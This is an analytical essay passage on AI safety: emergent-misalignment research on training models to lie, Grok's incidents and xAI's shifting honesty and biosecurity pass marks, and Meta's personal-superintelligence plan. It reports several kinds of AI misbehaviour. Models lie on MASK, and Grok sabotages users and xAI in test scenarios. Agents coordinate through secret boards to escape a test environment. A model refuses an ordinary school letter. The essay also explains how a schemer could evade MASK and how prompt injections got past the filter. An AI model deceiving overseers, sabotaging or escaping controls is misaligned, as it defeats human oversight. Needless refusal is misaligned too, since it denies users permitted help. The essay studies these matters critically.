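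The leading explanation is that the model adopts a character. Its first round of training includes text about all kinds of people, and it can start giving bad advice by imitating someone who would. Wang and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separated the model's internal activity into about two million features. They found the features that had become more active after the bad training and turned them up or down. Turning up the most influential one, which they named the "toxic persona", made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

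In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. HAL's story may be among them, and if so, it has helped teach models how an AI behaves when it goes wrong.

Other researchers doubt that a whole character takes over. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each test question was to the bad training data, based on the original model's internal activity. The less similar the question, the less evil the answer after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, also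 reduced misalignment by about half on average. If they are right, training a model to lie about politics would still be harmful, but mostly in conversations that resemble the lies, so calling the model "insane" would be inaccurate.

The effect can also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models' apparent recovery after a few good examples was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models that misbehave at similar overall rates can do so in quite different ways, so a single percentage is little evidence of whether a model has become, for example, dishonest or violent.

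None of this shows that falsehood is the cause. Insecure code contains no false statements. Neither do the numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, that Betley's team used to train a model that also gave malicious answers. One of the datasets that Li and colleagues used consists of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Bad values can also lead to lying. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models became less honest when as little as 1% of their training examples were misaligned.

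### A closer test

Testing Musk's claim requires training data that is harmless except for being false in a way the model can identify. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) created such data for *Knowingly Wrong* by generating wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five groups by how wrong they were. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, while one in the worst group placed it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an open Chinese model, on each group.

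Training on the mildest errors in mathematics led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, and training on the worst led to more than 60%. The other subjects showed the same trend. The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely but still assigned more probability to the true answer when choosing from a list, so they seem to have retained the correct information and learned to contradict it.

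The second experiment changed one fact at a time. This answers much of a possible objection to using very wrong answers, which is that they are also very silly, and a model that learns to be silly may give strange answers to everything. The researchers chose 12 recent events that the model already had right and wrote a false version of each. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model that had read a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The researchers left the instructions and stories out of the training data, so the model in training saw only questions and answers.

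Afterwards, they used a probe of the model's internal activity to score how true various statements looked to it. Their measure of how far the model still believed the real fact was:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated text)

All of the trained models asserted the falsehood. Among those trained on the answers given under orders, models that still believed the truth more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. For 11 of the 12 facts, the answers based on a story did less harm than those given under orders, and most of the models trained on the story-based answers had come to believe the falsehood.

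This is good evidence for half of Musk's argument, that making a model say what it does not believe can damage it. The damage can occur even when the lie is about something trivial, and it is hard to catch in advance, since a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the false data.

Musk also told Kamath that forcing an AI to believe falsehoods can drive it insane. The evidence here supports this half of his argument less well, because the models that believed the falsehood generally behaved better. A developer who wanted a model to spread a falsehood but otherwise behave well would do best to make it believe the falsehood first. The model's accuracy would suffer badly, but it would pass a test of honesty because it would be saying what it believed.

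As Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out, a correction that contradicts what a model knows looks the same to the model as a lie, whether or not the correction is true. Suppose Musk is right about some political question and Grok is wrong. If xAI trains Grok to give Musk's answer without changing what Grok believes, it is still training Grok to lie.

The study covers only one training method and two families of models, and it counts bad answers to questions as misalignment, not bad actions. It also did not test censorship, which matters because much of what Musk calls political correctness consists of declining to answer. A model can refuse to discuss something without saying anything false, as HAL could have done by telling the astronauts that the purpose of the mission was secret.

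The study also does not show that telling the truth makes a model good. Models trained on true answers behaved about as well as they had before, and that behaviour came from earlier training that covered much more than facts. To support Musk's claim, xAI would have to show that what Grok says matches what it internally represents as true, even when lying would earn it a higher reward. It would also need separate evidence about Grok's goals. xAI does set a limit on how often Grok may lie in tests.

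### Grok's record

The first known breach of Musk's rule came from inside xAI. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, now included an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved.

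This instruction was a small version of HAL's second order, since it told Grok to withhold information from its users. Grok did not break down as HAL did. When Fortune asked whether Musk amplifies disinformation, Grok answered yes. Marcus got a similar answer, which accused Musk of "a casual disregard for vetting". These answers count in xAI's favour, because a company that wanted only a flatterer would have trained Grok not to give them.

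In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. ZME Science calls the genocide claim a false narrative that Musk had promoted. The posts eventually disappeared, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification." It was the second time in about three months that the company had said someone changed Grok's public responses without permission.

ZME Science also describes Musk's promises to make Grok "less woke", and suspects him of preparing a more permanent change to its ideology. Musk would presumably say he was correcting errors, but the experiments with Qwen suggest that how he changes Grok matters as much as why. New evidence might change Grok's beliefs, whereas rewarding it for the preferred answer might change only its output.

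On 8 July 2025, Grok attacked Jews on X, Musk's social network, and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it was aware of the posts and was working to remove them, according to Fortune (2025), which wrote that Musk had put speed before safety to catch up with OpenAI. X responded by changing Grok's system prompts, which suggests that the company thought the problem lay at least partly in the prompts. The posts resembled the praise for the Nazis that Betley's team got in its work on emergent misalignment, but emergent misalignment comes from training.

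Grok's next scandal concerned sexualised images and had little to do with truth. By February 2026, people had used Grok to make more than a million of them, including fake pictures of real women and children, according to a TechCrunch article reposted as aggregoctt's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* On 1 December 2026, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* reported that the state was suing Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the company ignored warnings from its staff.

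These images are the clearest evidence against truthfulness as a safeguard. An image generator can draw a real woman undressed at a user's request without lying to the user or believing anything false. Grok could have followed Musk's rule perfectly and still made every picture, so only a value, or a rule based on one, would have stopped it.

In the most recent test of Grok's opinions, from October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol who to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok picked the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones. The two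 agreed in less than 10% of races, but this adds little information, because each chose one party so often that they could hardly have agreed in more than 11%.

Much of Grok's lean may come from its web search results. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39% of its answers, and posts on X appeared in 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. OpenAI objected that the study used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

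The study does not show that either model lied. Which candidate deserves a vote depends partly on what the voter cares about, so two models could give the same facts and still recommend different candidates. A model designed only to pursue the truth might reasonably have declined to answer, as Grok usually did when it could not search.

### What former staff said

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety work at xAI, announced in February 2026 that he was leaving. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of the company's founders had gone by then. At about the same time, two former employees spoke anonymously to The Verge, in accounts quoted by Mowshowitz. One said that "safety is a dead org at xAI" and that little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child abuse images. The other said that engineers put changes straight into the live product, for a long time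 without human review, and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equates safety with censorship.

Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. In a reply to Mowshowitz, he wrote that safety is everyone's job at xAI, not the job of "some fake department with no power". He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and rocket. Mowshowitz answered that both companies do have people who work specifically on safety.

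Making safety everyone's job can work, but usually only if somebody has the authority to stop a release. The 2025 incidents suggest that xAI lacked even a reliable way to stop one employee from rewriting Grok's instructions.

A former engineer, Devin Kim, has made similar complaints under his own name. He sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety, shortly before he was due to present them to the company's leaders (outlined in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Kim says he warned that Grok might stir up discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. According to the complaint, he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after the "MechaHitler" posts (Сизов, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026).

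These claims come from people who left xAI. Two of them are anonymous and one is in a legal dispute with the company. No court has ruled on Kim's claims. But the accounts are consistent with one another, and Musk disputed the need for a safety department without denying that xAI lacked one. xAI may have improved since then. Deutscher reported that Grok 4.7 came with safety upgrades in September 2026.

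### Quick fixes and open prompts

xAI's defenders can say that these were faults in a product, which the company fixed quickly, and that it was more open than its rivals. Babuschkin said as much in February 2025: "If you ask me, the system is working as it should". He had a point. Users found the instruction about Musk and Trump because they could read Grok's system prompt. If xAI had kept it secret, they might have noticed only that Grok had become kinder to two powerful men.

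Grok's failures have also been public, early and survivable, as Patel hopes failures will be when he recommends releasing AI gradually. SSI has avoided such embarrassments but has also missed the chance to learn from them.

However, open prompts do not show what xAI trained Grok on or which answers it rewarded, and a change to either could make Grok lie without any change to the prompt. They may also omit some instructions. Begeek reports that the voting study found signs of extra instructions in some of Grok's requests that the researchers could not see. These may be harmless technical text, but nobody outside xAI can check.

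Deleting a line from the prompt removes a fault that came from that line, but a fault that came from training may remain even when it seems to be fixed. Wang and colleagues got a misaligned model to behave well again by training it on about 200 good examples. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models trained on insecure code could look fine on the usual questions after as many as 10,000 good examples and still misbehave when a question resembled the original training.

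Mixing good data with bad hid the problem in the same way. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code. A company that retrained its chatbot after a scandal would need to test it on far more than the questions that caused the scandal.

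Some failures cannot be fixed. xAI can delete a post about Hitler within hours, but it cannot take back a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl once her classmates have saved it.

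## The pass marks in xAI's risk management framework

In a safety framework, a developer names the severe risks of its models, sets thresholds for them and commits to a response if a model crosses one. In August 2025, xAI added a limit on lying to its framework. Under the framework, xAI could release a model only if it lied in less than half of a test called MASK and answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. These pass marks are the closest xAI has come to a figure for how safe Grok must be. Within a week of adding the limit on lying, xAI had published a failing score for a new model, and it removed both pass marks in June 2026.

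### From the draft to the August 2025 version

The framework covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Malicious use means a person uses Grok to do serious harm, such as by making a nerve agent or attacking a power grid. Loss of control means an AI acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it.

xAI (2025) issued a first draft on 10 February 2025 and promised an update within three months. The draft, which xAI (2025) reissued ten days later, applied only to models not yet in development. For malicious use, it listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. xAI had not settled the limits, so it wrote "X%" for each and suggested a value in brackets. The table compares those values with the scores of Grok 4, which came out in July.

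| Test | Suggested limit | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology lab problems) | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 60% |
| ProtocolQA (repairing lab protocols) | 50% | 79% (experts) | 76% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes in lab protocols) | 20% | 38.4% (experts) | 47% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity) | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% |
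| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% (leading model of 2024) | 43% |

Grok 4 exceeded all six limits, but xAI ran these tests with the safeguards off to find out what the model knew. The draft framework used the limits to judge whether safeguards were adequate, so these scores don't prove that the product would have failed. xAI's report on Grok 4 gives no scores on these tests with the safeguards on.

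For loss of control, xAI suggested in the draft that a model should lie on less than 50% of the MASK benchmark. It also proposed four limits on a model's preferences, which researchers can estimate by having the model choose between many pairs of outcomes. How strongly the model prefers an outcome should correlate negatively with the coercive power that the outcome would give it. The correlations with other kinds of power and with the spread of AIs like itself should each be below 0.5. The model should also score above 0.2 for corrigibility, its willingness to let people change its values.

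xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed on 20 August, about three months late. In place of the six limits for malicious use, it had one. Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The four limits on what a model wants were gone, without explanation, although xAI still warned that AIs might develop values at odds with humanity's interests. It kept only MASK, at 50%. A number that had stood in brackets as an example was now xAI's only numerical limit for loss of control.

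The commitments also became weaker. In the draft, xAI considered its safeguards adequate only if Grok stayed within the thresholds, and it "would" shut a system down if letting it run made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. In the August version, xAI dropped the first commitment and changed "would" to "may". In both versions, xAI allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified.

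### How MASK works

MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy, the distinction that Musk's argument about truth tends to blur. It tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Here is a made-up item that follows its three steps:

1. Researchers tell the model that it is the press assistant of an aircraft manufacturer and must protect the company's reputation. A journalist asks whether flight-control software contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes. The researchers record the answer.
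2. In separate conversations, with no company to protect, they ask the same model the same thing in neutral terms. If its answers agree, they treat them as its belief.
3. They compare the belief with the answer it gave the journalist.

| Answer to neutral questions | Answer to the journalist | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software contributed | The software played no part | Lie |
| The software contributed | The software contributed | Honest |
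| The software contributed | The company's thoughts are with the families | No lie, because the model evaded the question |
| The software played no part | The software played no part | No lie, though the answer is false |
| The answers vary | The software played no part | No lie, because the model has no settled belief |

The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which a model lies. xAI required it to be below one in two, so a model could lie on 499 of MASK's 1,000 public questions and pass.

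Evasions and unsettled beliefs count in the model's favour, so even this understates how dishonest a passing model can be. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a model has no settled belief on 150, evades 250, answers 101 truthfully and lies on 499. It passes because it lied on only 49.9% of all the questions, but it lied on 83% of the 600 where it had a settled belief and didn't evade.

xAI could fairly reply that MASK's questions put models under pressure to lie, so a rate of 50% does not mean that Grok lies in half of its ordinary conversations. MASK also has a real advantage over many safety tests. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a post introducing it, covers results from 30 models, and *The MASK Benchmark*, another version of the post, expresses confidence that honesty does not improve with scale. A developer therefore cannot expect a better score just from building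 a bigger model, which is the trap that Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. This makes MASK a sensible test to choose, but it does nothing to justify a pass mark of 50%.

### Grok's scores

xAI publishes its results in model cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
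| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
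| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, missed the pass mark by more than 20 points six days after xAI published the mark. xAI suggested in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that safety training might be partly to blame, because it teaches the model to answer anything that does not show clear criminal intent. The company said the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant.

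This is a weak excuse, because the framework made no exception for coding models and programmers need honesty too. A coding model that lies about its work can leave them with software that fails. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) later reported an internal test of whether a model claims to have made edits or run commands that it never did. Grok 4.5 scored 84% for fully true reports, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the remaining 16% may be mistakes rather than lies, but they would still mislead a programmer who relied on them.

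Grok 4 Fast also missed the pass mark when it answered without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. In the card, xAI acknowledged that the deployed system prompt "does not include explicit instructions to avoid deceptive behavior", although it had written in the framework a month earlier that it "directly instructs its models to not deceive or deliberately mislead the user". It advised developers who needed a truthful model to add the instruction themselves.

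Grok 4.1 barely passed. Its score of 49% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three points either way, so xAI could not be confident that the true rate was below half. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says honesty training reduced the model's lying, but both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4.

The large improvement came in 2026, when xAI also changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a "modified version" of MASK and compares this with the 43% that Grok 4 scored on the original. The card does not explain the modification. xAI thought the model might be more honest because it had become better at following instructions.

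With MASK-Rectified, xAI stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously and knowingly playing a role. One argument for the change is that a model asked to write a villain's speech is not lying. But a model acting as a press assistant is also playing a role, and a journalist who prints its denial will mislead her readers. According to the introductory post, MASK covers professional communication and requests for disinformation, where a false answer could deceive somebody, so the new grading may excuse some of the lies that MASK was built to catch.

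Nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% comes from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading. xAI could show this by grading Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 with both methods.

The last two scores can be compared with each other, and the newer model did worse. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives Grok 4.6 a rate nearly three times that of Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, so the extra training may have made the model slightly less honest. Both rates are low, if the grading is fair.

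### One answer in twenty

xAI introduced the biology and chemistry mark in August 2025 but gave no score for it in the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. The first relevant figures came with Grok 4.1 in November. They describe the input filter, a separate program that blocks restricted requests before they reach the model. It missed 3% of the biology requests and none of the chemistry ones. When the requests included a prompt injection, text designed to override the system's instructions, it missed 20% and 12%.

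Only the first pair of figures meets the mark. The framework did not specify whether the mark applied to people trying to get around the safeguards, although anyone making a weapon presumably would try to. The model can still refuse a request that the filter misses, so the rate for the whole system may be lower.

A limit of 5% also protects less well against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 versions of a question would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. At 20%, four versions would be enough. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one version will probably catch similar ones. But an attacker can also learn from each refusal.

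Later results are better. On newer internal tests with all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 2.1% of dangerous biology queries and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry queries. Grok 4.6 refused every query in both categories.

xAI also corrected a mistake in its earlier cards. It had described its general test of harmful requests as covering six languages but had run only the English questions. In English, Grok 4 had answered almost none of them. Across all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7%. xAI deserves credit for admitting the error, though an outside auditor might have found it before three cards had gone out.

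### What a low score leaves open

In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), published two weeks after the August version, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk and that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". He was less worried about xAI's weak plans for preventing misuse, because they mattered mainly for a fraction of misuse risks. He reposted the review a week later, noting that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreements.

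He is right about MASK, and not only because the pass mark is lenient. MASK infers what a model believes from the model's own answers. Suppose a model intends to copy itself to another company's servers. If it denies this both when asked neutrally and when put under pressure, its answers agree and MASK records no lie. MASK catches only a model that admits the truth in one conversation and denies it in another, which a capable schemer would avoid doing.

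A model could also be perfectly honest and have bad goals, or behave well because it had recognised the test. xAI acknowledged the second problem in its framework. When xAI tested Grok 4.20 in simulated situations designed to elicit bad behaviour, 9% of the time the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. xAI noted that the model might have recognised tests more often without mentioning them.

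A high MASK score is also poor evidence of danger, because it doesn't distinguish a model that lies for its employer from a much more worrying one that deceives the people in charge of it. The press assistant lies because its employer wants it to, which is a kind of obedience, so it is in one sense under control.

The tests that xAI dropped in August 2025 were more relevant to safe superintelligence. When xAI asked Grok 4.20 what it would do if it had no duties or constraints, the model expressed desires to modify itself, increase its intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. It may only have been repeating science fiction about AI. xAI could have checked whether that was so by using the draft framework's proposed limit on how much a model should value the spread of AIs like itself.

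The same card includes tests of sabotage, which are also more directly relevant to loss of control than MASK is. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios and against xAI in 4%, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. The scenarios included evidence of terrible wrongdoing, such as a plan to flood a village, so some people would want these rates to be higher. xAI has not said what rates it would accept.

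### Launching without a report

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card on 9 July 2025, the day after the "MechaHitler" posts. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a report reckless. Both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but anyone could easily verify that the document was missing. Marks conceded that Anthropic and other leading labs had problems with their releases too, but said they at least tested their models beforehand and documented the results.

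xAI said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and is a co-author of MASK, also said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) finally appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch and on the same day as the framework. The public therefore learned the pass mark and Grok 4's passing score together, when the model was already in use.

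The February draft already set the mark at 50%, which suggests that xAI did not choose it after seeing the score. But xAI kept only this limit, which Grok 4 met, and dropped the draft's others, including six that Grok 4 had exceeded with its safeguards off.

A year later, Grok 4.5 also launched without a card, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, and the card is dated 14 July. Six days is much better than six weeks, but customers were still using the model before they could read about its risks. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises a detailed card for every frontier model but doesn't commit to publishing it by the day of release. The company said the main purpose of the Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities, and the safety results come after pages of coding and office-work scores.

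### The pass marks disappear

xAI revised the framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with a new California law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), as it was now called, kept both pass marks. It adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The August version had used more than 100 deaths or the same sum, and only for malicious use. The new definition also covers a model that evades its developer's control. xAI added that it would review risks such as evading oversight before using a model widely inside the company, where a dangerous model would run first.

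The next version, which xAI cites in the Grok 4.6 card, took effect on 30 June 2026. It omits the two pass marks and no longer mentions MASK (xAI, 2026). It follows a European code of practice and names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It refers to thresholds, "risk tiers" and safety margins but gives no figures for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that several companies' updated frameworks, including xAI's, sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

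Two weeks later, in the Grok 4.5 card, xAI called its honesty score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It also described the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold", but did not say what the threshold was. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test for which the draft had suggested a limit of 15%.

xAI could defend the change. A limit of 50% means little for a model that scores below 2%, and a fixed number tempts a company to train for the test. The new version is also stricter in one respect. xAI now promises not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable, whereas the old pass marks applied only to deployment.

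But xAI could have lowered the 50% limit to 5% instead of deleting it. Under the August version, readers of the Grok Code Fast 1 card could see that the model's score of 71.9% exceeded xAI's own limit. xAI could now publish the same score and judge the risk acceptable without breaking any rule in the current version.

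## Meta's promise of personal superintelligence for everyone

Musk and Sutskever hope to make superintelligence safe by giving it the right character. Mark Zuckerberg cares more about who gets to use it. He wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence, Meta's term for a superintelligent assistant that serves an individual's goals. No single person or AI would then have enough power to dominate the rest.

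### The letter of July 2025

Meta published Zuckerberg's letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct it "centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". Meta would instead give it to people to help them make things, have adventures or be better friends. He expected people's main computers to be devices such as glasses that see and hear what their users see and hear.

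Karpf (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, counted 616 words in Zuckerberg's letter and thought they amounted to "almost nothing at all". Twenty-six of those words are about safety. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name any of the concerns, and in the next sentence he returned to the subject of empowering people.

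Some readers doubted that Zuckerberg was talking about superintelligence. Mowshowitz, quoted in *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*, thought the argument made perfect sense if the word meant "cool tricks with smart glasses and LLMs [large language models] and algorithmic feeds". Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* reached a similar conclusion. If they are right, Zuckerberg was promising a consumer product, which does not require a theory of how to control something smarter than its makers.

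### Balance of power in place of alignment

That reading became harder to defend in August 2026, when Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay ten times as long. The essay includes plenty of domestic detail, such as his agent planning recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends, but it also discusses AI that improves itself and the danger of a single superintelligence that nobody can check. He told Heath (2026) that he wanted to challenge Silicon Valley's view that powerful models are dangerous and so must stay centralised.

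Zuckerberg argues that because people want incompatible things, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and so could not be good to everyone. Musk asks whose morality an AI should learn, and Zuckerberg answers that each assistant should learn its own user's. He defines alignment as making sure agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". People with competing interests already keep one another in check, and he thinks they will continue to if they all have superintelligence.

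Even people who dislike the essay accept part of this. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, calls it self-serving in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, but he also finds concentrated AI power "terrifying". A company with the only superintelligence could outwit every competitor and regulator, and even well-meaning staff would be choosing values for billions of people who never voted for them. As a small example, Zuckerberg says one leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. Such a refusal is a nuisance when people can try other chatbots, but if there were only one, its position on schooling would constrain everyone rather like a law.

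Meta's goal is also easier to work toward than Musk's or Sutskever's, because users can often tell whether an assistant has done what they asked, while nobody knows how to check whether an AI cares about sentient life.

Zuckerberg never states a success criterion, but his essay suggests one. He writes that to keep people in control, the "significant majority" of intelligence must work towards people's own goals. By that standard, Meta would have kept its promise if most of the world's artificial intelligence followed individuals' instructions. Because this criterion concerns who holds power, systems that nobody had good reason to trust could still meet it. Newton's main complaint is that Zuckerberg has redefined safety in this way, as distributing power instead of controlling the systems.

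Zuckerberg illustrates the idea with a lawsuit. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, she could win even when she was in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He is probably right about lawsuits, but most conflicts between people with powerful tools are less orderly. A court has a judge and rules of evidence, and the loser survives and can appeal.

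### What Meta takes for granted

For widely spread superintelligence to keep people safe, at least three things must be true:

1. Each assistant does what its user wants.
2. Users do not seriously harm one another with their assistants.
3. Meta's commercial interests do not bend what the assistants do.

Zuckerberg expects assistants to do what their users want because nobody will adopt an agent they do not trust. He concludes that once billions of people are using and scrutinising personal superintelligence, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

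But people can trust someone who does not deserve it. Bernie Madoff's clients, including banks and professional investors, left their money with him until his fraud collapsed in 2008. Billions of users would soon notice if an assistant booked the wrong flights, but they would be much worse at noticing one that served them well every day while waiting for a chance to pursue a different goal.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

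Zuckerberg also relies on the assistants to check one another. But Meta would serve its billions of users with a handful of models, so many users' assistants would have different instructions but the same weights, including any hidden flaw in them. Copies may also cooperate when they ought to compete. Platformer describes OpenAI agents that set up secret message boards to coordinate their hacking out of a test environment, and set them up again after OpenAI deleted them. Zuckerberg adds that the balance would be better still if several labs built models with different values. That would probably improve safety more than having many users would, because the AIs themselves would differ.

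### A town where every assistant obeys

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued when the letter came out that even assistants that do exactly what their users ask would not prevent the mass automation Zuckerberg wants to avoid. If Meta gives superintelligence to everyone, business owners will have it too, and "they will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can", as Futurism quotes him.

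In a hypothetical town, 100 firms each have ten employees on $50,000 a year. The employees spend 80% of their pay in the town, spread evenly over the firms, so each firm gets $400,000 of its sales from them. One owner asks her assistant how to raise profits. It can replace her ten employees for $150,000 a year in computing costs, saving her $350,000. Those employees spend $400,000 a year in town but only $4,000 of it at her firm, so the assistant advises her to replace them. This is good advice for her whatever the other owners do, and they all get the same advice from the same kind of assistant.

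| Each year | If one firm automates | If all 100 automate |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for each firm that automates | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Sales it loses | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Change in its profit, if other costs stay the same | +$346,000 | −$50,000 |
| People out of work | 10 | 1,000 |

Every owner ends up poorer than before, and a thousand people have lost their jobs. The employees also have superintelligent assistants, but the flawless job applications these write don't help because the firms have stopped hiring.

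Zuckerberg answers that people always find new things to want, and that someone with a superintelligent assistant could start her own business. Computing power will always be limited, so it may be used to invent new things if those are worth more than automating old jobs. He points out that 90% of people were once farmers, and their descendants did find other work. The table also leaves out prices, which would fall. So the town might recover, but that would depend on prices, taxes and new kinds of work, none of which the assistants' obedience would guarantee. The owners could agree to automate more slowly, and their assistants could help them negotiate, but each owner would still gain by breaking the agreement.

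### Users who want to do harm

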